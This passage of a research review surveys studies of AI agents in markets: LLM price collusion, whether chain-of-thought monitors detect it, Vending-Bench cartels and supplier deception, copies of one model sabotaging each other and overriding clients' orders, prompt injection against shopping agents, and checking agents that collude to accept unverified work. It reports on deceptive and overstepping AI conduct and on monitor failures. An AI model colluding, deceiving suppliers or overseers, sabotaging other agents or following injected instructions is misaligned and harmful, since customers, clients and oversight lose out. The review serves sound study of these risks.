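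Fish and colleagues did not find this effect of patience when they told GPT-4 agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. Prices stayed at about 1.69, and the agents mentioned price wars more often than before. An exact discount factor may affect prices even if a general remark does not, but the two teams also used different models.

Keppo and colleagues report that collusion breaks down as the number of sellers grows, and that with five sellers prices are only 3% above the competitive level. But they measure every market against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and adding sellers lowers the competitive price and raises the monopoly price. The table uses the correct benchmarks for each market. Its last column shows how far the price is above the competitive level, as a share of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

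| Sellers | Price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 73% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 42% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 26% |

Five sellers therefore charged at least 15% more than the competitive price. The true markup is probably higher, because prices in these markets never settled and Keppo and colleagues report only the lowest of the five final prices. Adding sellers beyond three lowered prices, but the agents were still far from competing fully.

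A smaller check with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini complicates the case for diversity. Two patient agents charged 2.31 on average, well above the monopoly price. The average fell to 2.00 when the agents differed in patience and to 2.09 when they differed in data. Keppo and colleagues count these lower prices as support for their main result. But each seller would earn about 24 per 100 customers if both charged 2.31, compared with 33 if both charged 2.00, so diversity brought the sellers closer to the most they could earn by colluding.

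### Eleven mixes of four models

*Who Leads and Who Collects*, from October 2026, varies the companies that supply the models. It fills a market of four sellers with the cheapest models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, each with its reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. It tests eleven combinations, running each one 20 times for 200 rounds. For each mix, the third column of the table gives the average of the profit gains that its models achieved in their own uniform markets.

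| Market | Profit gain | Average of uniform markets | Price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | – | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | – | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | – | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | – | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 | 1 |
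| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 5 |

Mixed markets had an average profit gain of 0.31 and uniform ones 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding Gemini tended to raise profits, and adding Claude without Gemini tended to lower them. None of these effects is statistically reliable on the study's main test after correcting for seven comparisons. The strongest evidence of an effect comes from the market with one of each model. A secondary test found a reliable drop in profits in that market, and customers there paid close to the competitive price.

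Profit gain can be low even when prices are very high. The four GPT sellers charged 2.62 on average and lost so many customers that they earned less than competitive sellers would have. In four of the 20 uniform Gemini markets, all the sellers kept their prices at 3.00, where each earned less than half the competitive profit. The Gemini agents described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

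Opening prices explain much of the pattern. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Both adjusted their prices for about 30 rounds and then rarely changed them. After that, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini sellers lowered their prices in the next round only 22% of the time and Claude sellers 18%. The study calls these outcomes collusion, but sellers so rarely punished price cuts that much of this looks more like inertia.

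That inertia benefits whoever charges slightly less. In markets of Gemini and DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers charged an average of 1.85 and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. The six-cent difference gave each DeepSeek seller extra profit equal to 28% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. In the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. In markets with one of each model, the order was the same except that Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek. A regulator that fined whichever seller kept prices up would often fine Gemini, which gained the least of the three more profitable models.

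Both studies found that using different models does not by itself protect customers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* also describes a third study with this result. *Institutional AI* (2026) repeated Lin and colleagues' game with models from OpenAI, xAI and Google, and pairs from different companies colluded about as much as pairs from the same one. Keppo and colleagues found larger effects from differences in patience, information and learning method, which a client cannot infer from a model's name.

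The two papers' conclusions about the number of sellers are harder to reconcile. Keppo and colleagues describe collusion among four sellers as weak and unstable, but in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, four Claude or four Gemini sellers usually settled quickly and earned most of a monopolist's profit. The DeepSeek results are closer, with four sellers averaging 1.51 in *Who Leads and Who Collects* and 1.63 in Keppo and colleagues' study, so the choice of model may account for much of the disagreement.

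### One price or a set of odds

The same model can also behave differently depending on the information it is given and how it has to answer. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market in which the cheapest seller wins every customer. Most ordinary learning programs end up competing in this market. After 10 million rounds, prices were near the competitive level in 20 of the 21 pairings of six such programs.

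Two language-model agents can keep prices high when each reads a list of past prices, including its rival's, and sets a single price every round. In another design, each agent receives a summary of its own past profits every 25 rounds and assigns a probability to each permitted price, and software draws the agent's prices using those probabilities. Two agents with this design move towards the competitive price.

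Suppose a seller charges 18 and its rival charges 17. An agent that sees both prices can stay at 18 and wait for the rival to raise its price, while an agent that sees only a summary learns that 18 earned nothing and becomes more likely to choose lower prices. The two designs differ in several ways at once, so the comparison does not establish which difference matters most. The summary-based design also needs far fewer calls to the model, so a firm might choose it to save money alone.

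When Bichler and colleagues paired agents of different designs, one agent sometimes held a high price while the other learned to charge just below it. The first agent occasionally cut its price to win some customers, then raised it again. Both agents kept their prices above cost but didn't settle on fixed prices, so an auditor who waited for prices to stabilise could miss the pattern.

Firms would have a reason to use such agents, because the agents earned more than ordinary learning programs by adapting faster. But most of this advantage disappeared against programs that used the rival's price to work out what they would have earned at every other price. Asker and colleagues had found that the same kind of information made Q-learning programs compete.

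### Reading the agents' reasoning

A language-model agent, unlike a Q-learning table, can write out its reasoning before it sets a price, and a regulator could read that reasoning. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested how much this would help. They had nine models play 300 rounds against copies of themselves in two-seller markets, had eight of the nine do the same in three-seller markets, and then scored the reasoning in two ways.

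Structural faithfulness measures whether the factors an agent writes about are the ones its prices respond to. In markets of two sellers, another language model lists the causal claims in the agent's reasoning, such as that the rival's price affects its own. Statistical tests then find which quantities actually help predict which others. The score is

(overlap + agreement on direction + 1 − unshared links / 2) / 3

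where overlap and unshared links are shares of all the links found by either method, and agreement on direction covers only the shared ones. Suppose the reasoning links an agent's price to its rival's price and to its own sales, while the tests link it to the rival's price and to its own profit. One link in three is shared, and if its direction matches, the score is (1/3 + 1 + 2/3) / 3 = 0.67. A score that sounds respectable can therefore go with a rather poor match. For three sellers, Lee and Park use a simpler measure, which compares the rivals an agent mentions with the rivals whose prices help predict its own.

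Intent faithfulness compares the attitude in an agent's reasoning with the prices it sets. Lee and Park classify each round's reasoning as competitive, cooperative or neutral, and each price as below, above or close to the rival's previous one. They measure how far apart the two sets of proportions are, from 0 if they match to 1 if they do not overlap.

| Model | Profit gain, two sellers | Profit gain, three sellers | Structural faithfulness, two sellers |
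|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | −0.55 | 0.86 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | −0.68 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.89 | – | 0.68 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | −0.59 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 | 0.67 |

Structural faithfulness, or how accurately a model described the influences on its prices, had no clear relationship with profit. GPT-5 was the most accurate and still charged high prices, so a monitor that looked only for misleading explanations would not have flagged it. The Claude models' stated attitudes matched their actions most closely, as they wrote about cooperating and priced accordingly. A regulator who read their reasoning for its content could have noticed the cooperation, so the paper's subtitle, *Why Chain-of-Thought Monitoring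 Cannot Detect Collusion*, is too strong for these models.

Both measures also work poorly when collusion is stable. Two sellers that stay at 1.90 count as neutral because their prices are equal. An agent that watches its rival closely but has no reason to change its price may score badly on structure, since a constant price gives the statistical tests nothing to detect.

Searching for suspicious words would not work much better. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, words such as "collude" and "collusion" appeared in 34% of DeepSeek's notes, 23% of Gemini's, 21% of Claude's and 0.1% of GPT's. A monitor searching for these words would have flagged DeepSeek most often and GPT almost never, even though DeepSeek's uniform markets had the lowest prices and GPT's had the highest. Lee and Park conclude that regulators should mainly check prices.

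The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 also count against treating collusion as a fixed trait of a model, as *Who Leads and Who Collects* does. Four Haiku sellers reached a profit gain of 0.79 in that paper, while in Lee and Park's market two reached only 0.37 and three only 0.19. Theory predicts the lowest gain with four sellers. But the four sellers saw 20 rounds of prices and kept notes, while Lee and Park's agents saw only the previous prices and their own cumulative profit. Lee and Park also averaged profits over whole runs instead of the last 50 rounds.

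The pairs of Llama sellers had negative profit gains. They lost money on average, which means they often sold below cost. This would not help customers in the long run, because a firm would soon replace such an agent, perhaps with one that had learned to keep prices high.

### From the laboratory to a market of services

Most of these experiments use the same demand formula and parameter values. Customers see every price at once, costs never change and no new seller enters. Fish and colleagues added random changes in demand and differences in quality, and prices stayed high. But the simulated customers lacked the options the investment firm had in the earlier examples, such as awarding a year's work in one auction or hiding the bids. None of these markets had more than five sellers, so the results are weak evidence about a client choosing among a hundred services.

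The prompts make profit the main goal and usually tell the agent to think long-term. A real firm might also tell its agent to obey competition law or keep customers happy. These instructions could change the results a great deal, since a single sentence about undercutting had a large effect.

The agents may also be recalling textbook games. Keppo and colleagues leave this possibility open, and Lin and colleagues chose a game with two goods partly because less has been written about it. Some of the behaviour does not look recalled, since no textbook recommends staying at 3.00 when the monopoly price is 2.05. Fish and colleagues worry that future models will learn from published research on collusion, including their own. An agent that recalled a collusive strategy in the laboratory could also recall it in a real market if it recognised the situation. The situation is easy to recognise when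 two sellers post a price for the same product every round, and much harder when a service must quote for forty unfamiliar filings without knowing who else is bidding.

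## Simulated businesses and trial marketplaces run by AI agents

In the pricing experiments, an agent could affect its rivals only by changing its price. Sellers in a real market can also write to one another, break promises, complain to the market's operator and interfere with each other's work. Researchers have started to give language-model agents some of these options, and to give customers agents of their own.

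### Sellers that can talk

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a Bertrand pricing game with three to eight sellers. Each paid a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. When the researchers gave the sellers a private channel, one wrote in the first round that a price war would only hurt everyone's margins. By round 3 the sellers had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, a forum post, reports similar behaviour in eight-round auctions. The agents used a message channel to negotiate and enforce price floors, although no prompt suggested it.

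The agents in Fish and colleagues' experiments could not send messages and had 300 rounds to find a high price. Communication seems to help agents find high prices faster, and may also weaken the protection that comes from having more sellers. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, five sellers that could not communicate came much closer to competing than two did, while Anthropic's sellers made agreements in groups of up to eight. But Anthropic does not report the prices they charged, so it is unclear whether eight sellers profited from their agreement as much as three did.

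The sellers also matched one another's prices to the penny when they had no private channel and could see only a public board of listings. Anthropic counts this as collusion. Matching alone would not prove it, because competing sellers with identical costs also end up at the same price. A matched price well above those costs would suggest collusion.

### A year of running vending machines

In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by the safety-testing company Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The model starts with $500 and has to find suppliers, negotiate, restock and set prices. Its score is its bank balance at the end. Some suppliers are adversarial, deliveries fail and customers demand refunds, according to the research group Epoch AI's description of the test, also titled *Vending-Bench 2*. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run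 machines at the same location.

In mid-2026, Andon Labs put Kimi K3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the Arena together. The models could email one another under pseudonyms, as Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 as soon as the others agreed, according to a news account quoted by Reece (2026).

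Each machine can make more money by undercutting the agreed price. Suppose the three machines sell 300 bottles between them and customers go to the cheapest. If all three charge $2.15, each sells 100 bottles and makes a $65 profit. If one charges $2.14 while the others keep to $2.15, it sells all 300 and makes $192.

*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a news report in Ukrainian, describes what happened next. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused its rival of manipulation but said it would not report this to the simulated management, because undercutting was competition, not fraud. When Opus 5 also cut its price to $2.14, GPT-5.6 Sol complained to management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus 5. Management gave the same noncommittal reply to every message and never intervened. GPT-5.6 Sol was trying to get the market's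 operator to enforce the cartel's price, so an operator that acts on reports from rivals needs to check what they are complaining about.

The agreement was much less stable than the high prices in the simpler games, where many Claude and Gemini sellers hardly reacted when a rival undercut them. The way the Arena rewards its players may partly explain this. *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's safety report for an earlier model, quotes a prompt under which the less profitable agents face shutdown after a year. A fixed end date removes the future profits that keep a cartel together. A contest for survival also gives each seller a reason to want its rivals to do badly, which ordinary sellers do not have. The prompt may therefore encourage ruthless behaviour in general while making cartels harder to maintain.

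The tendency to fix prices has varied a great deal between models, and even between successive versions of one model.

| Model | Where Andon Labs tested it | Price-fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Arena | Formed a cartel |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Other business simulations | 4 of 12 runs |
| Claude Fable 5 | Other business simulations | 9 of 12 runs |
| Claude Opus 5 | Arena | Proposed or joined cartels in 6 of 6 games |
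| Claude Opus 5.5 | Arena | None in 4 games |
| GPT-6 Sol | Arena | None in 4 games |
| Grok 4.7 | Arena | None in 4 games |

Futurism reported the Opus 4.6 cartel in early 2026. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less often than its predecessors. The comparison with Fable 5 comes from Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. With twelve runs per model, a gap as wide as nine to four would appear about one time in ten even if the two models behaved alike. Fable 5 was also the only model to start price collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena.

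The change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is harder to attribute to chance. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports about thirty occasions on which Opus 5.5 considered collusion and rejected it, so it had opportunities to collude. A change in training may explain the difference, but the Arena games cannot test this because the two versions differ in many ways and Opus 5.5 also faced different rivals. To find the cause, a developer would have to train two copies of a model that differed only in the suspected part of the training.

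An AI agent can refuse to join a cartel and still avoid competing on price. Fable 5 wrote to a rival that it would not enter any agreement to fix prices, while privately planning to match the rival's prices, according to NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*. A regulator who read only the emails would have seen a clear refusal. The plan was visible in the model's private reasoning, as it was for the Claude sellers whose reasoning Lee and Park studied.

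The models that stayed out of cartels still treated others badly. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00 for a soda when it was paying $1.35, and the new supplier matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments in its notes. Miller and Drexler expected reputations to deter this kind of cheating, but reputations only help if somebody finds out, and the supplier that matched the false price had no way of checking it.

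When models ran their machines alone for a year, GPT-6 Astra earned the most, with an average final balance of $15,515, and according to Andon Labs it did so without ever lying. Opus 5 averaged $11,182 and Opus 5.5 $9,235. Epoch AI notes that Andon Labs estimates a good human strategy could reach about $63,000, so even GPT-6 Astra had far more to gain from running the business better than from cheating a supplier out of 35 cents a can.

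### Shared machines and conflicting orders

Agents can also harm one another when they aren't competing for customers. In another Anthropic experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. They had no other way to coordinate, and they soon began sending automatic requests thirty times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

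Agoric computing was supposed to solve this problem. The requests cost the agents nothing, although each one slowed the system for everyone else. At a tenth of a cent each, the 2.4 million requests would have cost $2,400, or about $20 for every job that got through, and an agent with a limited budget would have had a reason to wait its turn. Anthropic suggests a different remedy, a central forum where agents can agree on rules for sharing. The risk, as its own pricing game shows, is that agents can also use such a channel to agree on a price floor. An operator might reduce this risk by making the forum public, but sellers also matched prices through a public board.

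The jam was so severe partly because agents built on one model tend to make the same choices. In an early version of another experiment, 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, and 18 gave their first code branch the same name. Waldspurger and colleagues feared in 1992 that agents making the same choices would make computer markets unstable. Similarity also does not always help agents cooperate. When Anthropic's agents played a repeated game in which each could cooperate or cheat, they all settled on the same strategy and cheated at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward.

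Copies of the same model can work against one another. On a shared machine, Anthropic told each of three copies to convert the same software into a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, locked one another out and disguised what they were doing. Anthropic did 120 runs for each model, each lasting up to four hours.

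With Claude Mythos 5, the conflicts ended in a truce in 98% of runs. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most conflicts either ended when one agent took control by force or did not end. But greater ability did not reliably prevent the use of force. Mythos-class agents often locked the others out before making peace, and Anthropic warns that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly.

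The debate between Drexler and Yudkowsky treated copies of one model as the systems least likely to betray each other. In this experiment, conflicting instructions were enough to make copies work against each other. This result supports Drexler's view that a language model takes on the role it is given and need not pursue one goal across all its copies. It does not show whether more capable systems that share a goal of their own would also work against each other, because these agents had no common aim beyond their assigned tasks.

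A truce between agents is not always good for their clients. In many of the peaceful runs, the agents cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict and asked for a person to step in. In several runs with Mythos 5, however, they chose between their three clients' conflicting orders without asking anyone, by holding a contest to see which programming language ran fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour its own side, and the losing agents then abandoned their clients' instructions.

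Access limits like those Miller and Drexler proposed would have prevented most of the sabotage. Each agent had enough authority to shut the others out of the shared machine, which is more than it needed to convert a program.

### Agents that shop

Competition protects customers only if they compare what sellers offer. *Magentic Marketplace* tests whether AI agents do this on their behalf. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft project, built a simulated market in which up to 100 customers' agents looked for meals or building work among up to 300 businesses' agents. Each customer wanted certain items and one or two extras, such as parking. The measure of success was

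customer's gain = value of the order if it meets every requirement − price paid

where the value is twice the average price of the items. If the dishes usually cost 20 in total, an order that meets every requirement is worth 40, and a customer who pays 18 gains 22. If the restaurant turns out to have no parking, the same customer loses 18.

When the market's search function showed each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. Results were worse with ordinary keyword search, but the leading companies' models still did better than a customer who picked the cheapest restaurant with the right menu without knowing about the extras, so asking businesses questions was useful.

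When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from three to a hundred, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Adding sellers is a standard remedy for collusion, but it depends on customers finding the seller that undercuts the others. Businesses that agents never contact put little pressure on prices.

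The agents were also strongly biased towards the first offer they received. They accepted it between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever accepted the third. The bias was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, choosing the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. The customer loses nothing by taking the first offer if the later ones are no better, but an agent that does not wait cannot know whether they are. In the game with the 1990s pricebots, sellers stayed at the monopoly price when no customer compared prices. Agents that take the first acceptable offer would have the same effect, without any agreement among the sellers, and businesses would gain more from answering quickly than from charging less.

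Bansal and colleagues then let some businesses cheat in their self-descriptions. These businesses invented awards and reviews, spread alarm about rivals, or inserted text that looked like an instruction to the customer's agent, a technique called prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. Prompt injection often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the cheating business. Fake awards and popularity claims also led the small models to send extra payments to cheating businesses.

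These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may shop better. The market was also static, so businesses had no track records and agents could not learn from bad purchases. It therefore lacked the reputations that honest trade depends on in Miller and Drexler's design, but it also lacked the repeated contact that sellers need to sustain a cartel. A market with repeat customers could turn out better or worse.

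### When one side has the better agent

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real people and real goods. In December 2025, the company interviewed 69 of its employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then gave each an agent with a budget of $100. For a week, the agents posted advertisements, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system, and nobody could intervene. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one in which an agent bought a man a snowboard he already owned. The employees then met to hand over the goods. On average, they rated the deals as fair.

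Anthropic had secretly run four versions of the market side by side and only carried out the trades from one. In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Opus or by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences were about 13% and 12% of the average price, which was about $20. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when an Opus agent sold it and $38 when a Haiku agent did.

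The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a scale with a midpoint of 4, and people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily occur by chance.

The wording of instructions mattered far less than in the pricing games, where one sentence about undercutting could change prices substantially. People who told their agents to bargain hard did not get detectably better prices once Anthropic controlled for their higher asking prices. Good instructions might therefore not make up for a client's weak agent.

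This was a friendly market among colleagues spending gift money, so the stakes were low. But it is relevant to Kulveit and colleagues' argument that people could lose economic influence without a takeover. Markets correct bad service when customers leave, and customers have no reason to leave if they think their deals were fair. If companies can afford better agents than their customers can, the customers' small losses could add up over thousands of trades, even with every agent doing its best for its client.

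### Services that check one another

Drexler proposes having other services check the work of unreliable ones. Only one critic needs to speak up, but the client or the rest of the group also has to listen. Anthropic tested this by dividing facts among four agents that had to choose between two options. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, while the facts that only individual agents held favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. The groups failed without any agent lying, because agents either kept the decisive fact to themselves or gave way once the others seemed to agree.

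In a related test, an agent had to pick routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent could have identified the liar because the scouts' reports overlapped and false ones eventually contradicted true ones. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy while Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62%. More capable models do better at both tasks, but a client who relies on cheap critics may benefit little from using several.

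In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied AI agents that had stopped following the rules for checking each other's work. Two agents each inspect a short piece of code, decide whether it has a bug, and then judge each other's work. An agent may accept the other's work only if it has seen the complete log of how the other did it. But the agents can exchange only 200-character messages, and the logs are 2,000 to 24,000 characters long, so the rule always requires them to reject. The reward encourages them to accept, because an agent earns 10 points whenever its verdict matches the real quality of the work, and the work is usually good.

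New agents reject each other's work at first, but after some rounds of reward, many pairs start accepting it based on a summary. Cahyono counted a round as collusive when both agents did this, and treated collusion as established after two such rounds. Cahyono then saved the pair's history and restarted from it repeatedly with one thing changed. The study used 15 histories for each of three models. The table shows the share of later rounds in which both agents accepted.

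| What changes | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| The reward ends, and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Accepting without the log costs 10 points | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with a message explaining the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| A new agent replaces one of the pair, and the reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
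| A new agent replaces one of the pair, and the reward ends | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both agents lose their memory, and the reward ends | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The agents needed a reward to start colluding, but they continued after it ended. Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded.

The penalty's failure is not very surprising, because the agents had only four rounds to notice a small difference in points. Suppose the other agent's work is good 90% of the time and a wrong verdict earns nothing. With the penalty, accepting brings an average of 9 − 10 = −1 point a round and rejecting brings 1 point, a difference of only 2 points. A heavier penalty might have worked better. For GPT-6-Luna, explaining the penalty made far more difference than the penalty alone.

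Replacing one agent helped less than the zeros in the table suggest. When the reward had ended, the newcomer always rejected unverified work, so the pair no longer colluded. But the remaining agent still accepted it in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini, so half of the checking was still unreliable. When the reward continued, collusion usually returned. With Gemini, it returned within five rounds in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15 when both agents were new. Collusion also returned in 69 of the 90 runs in which the newcomer used a different company's model.

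Q-learning sellers, by contrast, stopped charging high prices when they met an unfamiliar rival. Cahyono argues that a language-model agent comes to believe a summary is good enough and can carry that belief to any partner. But this compares pricing with checking, and the habit might not carry over to prices. Cahyono also tried two market games, but new agents in them did not start out competing, so the results could not distinguish a persistent cartel from agents that kept doing what they had done before.

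Wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion in every history, which is good evidence for Drexler's advice to clear a service's memory between jobs. When Cahyono removed only one kind of record (the agents' past messages, their private notes or the reasons for past verdicts), collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and missing record. A client can fully reset services it runs itself, but when it buys checks from outside companies, it has to trust them to do the same. The records that build a seller's reputation are also often the ones the client would want erased.

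These agents faced a rule they could not satisfy, and relying on a summary was a sensible way to get the job done. They were not hiding bad work. When Cahyono removed the message limit, told the agents that full logs would now fit, and planted faulty work, agents that had been colluding accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases. The danger is that, before such a repair, a client who sees two acceptances would believe that two services had read the logs. Making the rule possible to follow ended the collusion at once, without fines or a monitor, but Cahyono had built the flaw into the game and so knew where to find it.

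## Evidence from pricing software and AI agents in real use

Companies have used software to set prices for years, so researchers can check whether real customers paid more. Researchers rarely see the software itself and usually have to infer its behavior from the prices.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a government database as it happens. Drivers use the data to find cheap fuel, and pricing programs can use it to track rivals' prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used the data to study what happened after pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017.

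The researchers did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from pricing behaviour, as two of them explain in an article of the same name (Clark and Ershov, 2023). They measured how many times a day each station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each of these four measures, they used a statistical test to find the week when the station's behaviour changed most sharply. If at least two measures changed within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

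A well-managed station might be more likely to buy the software and also earn more for other reasons. To account for this, the team predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since head offices often help stations pay for new technology. With this method, adoption raised margins by about 15%. The estimate could still be wrong if head offices changed something else about pricing at the same time.

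Assad and colleagues found no increase in margins when gas stations with no nearby rival adopted pricing software. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and then by almost 40%. Software can raise margins without weakening competition, for instance by predicting demand better, but that should also have raised margins at stations with no nearby rival.

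Reaction speed may explain this. Suppose two stations each sell 100 litres an hour at a margin of 8 cents a litre, and one cuts its price by 1 cent. Until its rival responds, it sells 150 litres an hour at a margin of 7 cents and earns an extra €2.50 an hour. Once the rival matches the cut, it sells 100 litres an hour again and earns €1 an hour less than before the cut. If the rival's manager takes five hours to respond, the station gains €12.50, which it would take 12.5 hours of matched prices to lose. If a program responds within five minutes, the station gains only 21 cents and loses it in about 12 minutes. A program can therefore still profit from undercutting a slow human rival, but two fast programs have little reason to undercut each other.

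The stations' behaviour fits this explanation. In a draft of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) reported that after both stations in a two-station market had adopted the software, each became more likely to match the other's price cuts immediately. Their responses to price increases did not change. Margins started to rise only about a year after both had adopted it, which the team took as a sign that the programs were gradually learning that undercutting was unprofitable. A year contains about 105,000 five-minute rounds, far fewer than Q-learning programs typically needed in the laboratory, but commercial programs also train on past sales.

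This is the best field evidence that programs have learned to collude, though it is indirect. A fixed rule to match every price cut would produce the same reactions, although margins should then have risen sooner. The researchers also could not tell whether competing stations used the same company's software, which might have shared information between them. Between the draft and the final version, the estimated share of adopters fell from 30% to 20% and the average effect on margins rose from 9% to 15%. The estimated increase in margins where every station adopted barely changed, so it depends less on how the researchers identified adopters.

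### Online shops

Pricing software can also make competition fiercer. Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* finds that online merchants who started using automatic repricing tools cut their prices by about 17%, and that prices in their markets fell by about 10%. This resembles the price wars among pricebots in the 1990s.

The companies that sell these tools responded with "resetting" strategies, in which the program regularly raises its price to get rivals to follow, and the undercutting then restarts from a higher level. People designed these strategies, so the programs did not have to learn them. When a merchant adopted one in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, market prices eventually rose by 11.4%. In a market that experienced both average effects, a price of 100 would fall to about 90 and then return to just over 100. According to Musolff's model,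 the average price over a cycle would equal the monopoly price, and prices could rise significantly as more merchants adopt resetting. The cycles were still rare in the data.

Differences in how quickly sellers can change their prices can raise prices too. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices of allergy medicines from five large online retailers. Two retailers could change their prices within the hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them only early on Sunday mornings. For the same products, the daily retailer charged 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

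The sellers in Wu and Zeevi's example illustrate why. Each has zero costs and faces demand of 2.5 − own price + 0.4 × rival's price. If they set prices simultaneously, both charge 1.56 and earn 2.44. If instead one can change its price only once a week and the other responds immediately with its most profitable price, the slow seller knows that any cut will lead its rival to cut too. It therefore charges 1.63 and earns 2.45, while the fast seller charges 1.58 and earns 2.48. Both earn more than when they set prices simultaneously, and customers pay more, without any agreement or punishment.

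Retailers also differ in other ways, such as how often their customers compare prices, so speed may not explain the whole 30% gap. Brown and MacKay fitted a model to the retailers' prices and market shares and estimated that the pricing technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%. Their later paper, *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (2025), shows that one fast seller can push prices up considerably even if its rival cares only about immediate profit and cannot collude, and that customers can end up worse off than under collusion.

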